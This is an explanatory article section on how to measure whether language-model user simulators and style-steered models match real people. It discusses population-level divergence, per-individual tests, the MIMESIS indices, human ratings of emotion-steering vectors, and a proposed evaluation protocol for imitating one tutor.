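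### Comparing whole populations of conversations

Another way to avoid relying on a single recorded turn is to compare thousands of conversations at once. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for models that play the user of an AI assistant:

1. They gave the simulator the goal of a real conversation and let it talk to a fixed assistant.
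2. A language model described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, covering requests, reactions to the assistant, background information, communication style and dialogue acts.
3. An embedding model converted the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 500 groups.
4. They compared the share of real conversations in each group, $P$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q$.

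Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. They also report $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which rises when a simulator fails to reproduce things real users do, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which rises when it does things real users rarely do.

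The evaluation covered 24 simulators, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. The table's first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Source of the user's turns | Gap on coding | Gap on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, trained on Reddit opinions | 0.247 | 0.531 |
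| UserLM, trained on real users' turns | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, chosen at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |

UserLM's training data overlapped with the test conversations, so its figures may be inflated. Every simulator is still far from the level of other real users. On coding, Gemini produced too few terse, commanding messages and too many greetings and thanks.

The method depends on the behaviour descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead, all the simulators appeared close to real users, which they attribute to shared words and subject matter. The clusters also made sense to people. Fifteen annotators saw two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

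Choosing between Gemini and GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation reduced the gap on both tasks. The random choice uses no information about the user, so it can improve the match with the population without making any one simulated user more like the real one.

### Matching everyone and no one

In a hypothetical group of four tutors who teach equally often, two use an emoji in 10% of their turns and two in 50%, so the overall rate is 30%. One simulator swaps the two pairs' rates. Another copies each tutor correctly, but the developer runs 80% of its conversations with the two tutors who use few emojis.

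| | Tutors at 10% | Tutors at 50% | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tutors | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Habits swapped | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Correct habits, wrong mix of tutors | 10% | 50% | 18% |

The first simulator matches the population perfectly, including its spread, but models every individual tutor incorrectly. Any measure that pools the conversations before comparing them can't detect this error. The second simulator models each tutor correctly but doesn't match the population, which is easy to fix by changing the mix of tutors.

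A test for individuals therefore has to track each speaker's identity. In October 2026, Mehri, Laban and colleagues included such a test in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a conversation and describe the user's task and, separately, the user's general behaviour. A fixed simulator then used these descriptions to play the user. During training, judges compared the simulated user with the real one and explained what the descriptions had missed, and the model learned to write the corrected descriptions directly.

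Descriptions from the trained model scored 4.95 on a 10-point scale of similarity to the real user, compared with 3.41 before training and 3.90 for descriptions by GPT-5.5. The judge agreed with the researchers' choices on 88 of 100 pairs, but the researchers had excluded pairs that the judge scored equally. Behaviour descriptions also reduced the population-level gap, from 0.354 with the task alone to 0.273.

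For the individual test, the researchers took 147 people with at least two conversations each. They kept the task the same and changed only the description of behaviour:

- Adding a description of a random stranger already made the simulation more faithful than having none, because it gave the simulator concrete instructions on how real users behave.
- A description based on the same person's other conversation did better than the stranger's for every trained version of the model, but the improvement was modest.
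- A description based on the target conversation itself did much better than either.

Replacing a stranger's description with the person's own improves the result modestly, and only this gain is specific to the individual. The comparison parallels the swap test for the tutors' steering strengths. The result with the person's own description overstates how well the simulator would predict that person's behavior in a new conversation, because the description came from the conversation the simulator had to reproduce.

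Mehri and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 mini to find a person's second conversation among four candidates. It succeeded for 44% of the 147 people when it read the full conversations, and for 51% when it read the trained model's descriptions of behaviour. Guessing would succeed for 25%. The difference between the two results is only ten people, so it could be partly due to chance. Both results show that one conversation reveals little about who is speaking, even when a real person wrote every turn.

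### MIMESIS and behavioural indices

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to simulate users that AI agents can practise with. They used human conversations, 2,155 conversations in which users had reported their own thoughts, and reinforcement learning covering 13 awkward behaviours, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

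One of the paper's tests, RealUserSim, compares each simulated conversation with its real counterpart and records whether the two match on persona, linguistic style, technical competence, interaction and pacing. The 9-billion-parameter model matched 94.0% of the time on average, compared with 80.6% for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models. This test does compare each simulation with a specific user, but the paper doesn't report how often a simulated conversation would also match a different user's. Several models were also already close to 100% on persona.

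The User-Sim Index compares totals instead. For a feature with the value $M$ in the simulated conversations and $H$ in the human ones, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

With the four tutors, the simulator that swapped their habits would score 100 for emojis, since both values are 30%. The simulator that copied every tutor correctly would score 75, because of its mix.

The index is still useful for finding what simulated users in general get wrong, especially because Phan and colleagues give a human reference based on agreement between annotators. The table includes Osim-8B, an earlier simulator.

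| | Human reference | MIMESIS-9B | Osim-8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 51.8 | 62.1 | 55.2 |
| Disclosing information | 97.9 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 89.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 74.5 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Overall | 91.8 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The overall score also depends on whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. This matters because the three commercial models made the agent's job too easy. An agent that completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users completed 82% to 84% when these models simulated the users.

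MIMESIS-9B reacts to errors about as people do, but it scores 36 points below the human reference on communication style, which covers features such as wordiness and politeness. Osim-8B has almost the same overall score, but its individual scores differ. A developer who wants to imitate one tutor's manner would learn more from the individual scores than from the total.

Another test in the paper shows that a model can match real users' style more closely than another model does and still seem less human. A judge rated how similar each model's writing style was to the real users', and gave Claude Opus 5 a 3.92 out of 5 and MIMESIS-9B a 3.70. But when the judge had to tell simulated conversations from human ones, its accuracy was 42.3 points from chance for Claude and 38.7 points for MIMESIS-9B.

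Rankings also change from one test to another. An 8-billion-parameter HumanLM model matched real users 28.4% of the time on RealUserSim, below the 44.4% of an untrained Qwen3 8B. In the population comparison, however, a HumanLM model trained on Reddit opinions was among the best on coding. The two may be different versions of HumanLM, but a developer still shouldn't choose a model for one purpose based on a score designed for another.

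### What people notice in steered text

Language models did most of the judging in these studies. Since LLM judges tend to favour model-written prose, a developer also needs to know whether people notice a method's changes. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested this for emotional tone in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They computed a vector for each of six emotions by taking the average activations for Reddit comments labelled with that emotion and subtracting the average for the other categories. They then added a vector at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to steer its output. Each of 190 participants rated 48 texts for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7.

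| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for five of the six emotions. The texts were still easy to understand at a little under half of the maximum strength, but became harder to understand beyond that. Readers also noticed side effects that an automatic classifier mostly did not detect. With the fear vector, they saw more sadness too, while the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. The exception was anger, where readers saw more disgust and the classifier's disgust scores also rose.

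Readers disagreed a good deal. Except for surprise, a single reader's ratings had a reliability between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Averaging ten readers' ratings raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. Ratings of a tutor's warmth would probably vary as much, so one or two annotators are too few to judge a single reply.

These participants rated how angry or joyful a text was, not whether it sounded like a particular person. In a study of this kind, a vector that raised a simulated tutor's apparent warmth from 2 to 5 would count as a success even if the real tutor's warmth was 3.

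### A sufficient test for one tutor

To find out whether a model has learned to write like Tutor 102, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Hold out whole lessons.** The test turns should come from later lessons that played no part in training the model, computing a vector or choosing the settings. Splitting one lesson between training and testing would let the model see how the tutor was writing that day.
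2. **Sample several replies to each context.** Five would show whether the model varies as much as the tutor does. The developer should average their scores instead of keeping the best one. In the October study by Mehri and colleagues, taking the best of three attempts raised the trained model's score from 4.95 to 6.02 without any change in the model.
3. **Add other speakers.** For each context, the developer also generates replies with another tutor's settings and with the pooled model, and asks two or three colleagues of Tutor 102 to write what they would have said. Everyone answers the same student, so the topic can't give the tutor away.
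4. **Find raters who know the tutor.** Colleagues and regular students could do this, as could the tutor, provided that the lessons are old enough to have been forgotten. Without knowing the source of a reply, they answer separately whether a person could have written it, whether it suits the student, and whether it sounds like Tutor 102.

Few people know any one tutor well, so it may be impossible to find ten raters per reply. The developer can partly make up for this by testing more contexts, since the aim is to compare models, not to score each reply precisely. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points.

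The model's score should be compared with the score for the speaker's real utterances. Suppose raters are asked which of two replies is Tutor 102's, and they pick the tutor's real reply over a colleague's in 75% of pairs. If they pick the model's reply over the colleague's in 73% of pairs, the model is about as recognisable as the tutor. At 52%, it has learned almost nothing specific to the tutor, even if every reply sounds human and helps the student. At 95%, it is probably exaggerating the tutor's habits, and the developer should check how often it uses characteristic words such as "Fab". If raters can't tell the tutor's real replies from a colleague's, either the tutor has no recognisable style in these contexts or single turns are too short to show it. The developer should then repeat the comparison with whole lessons.
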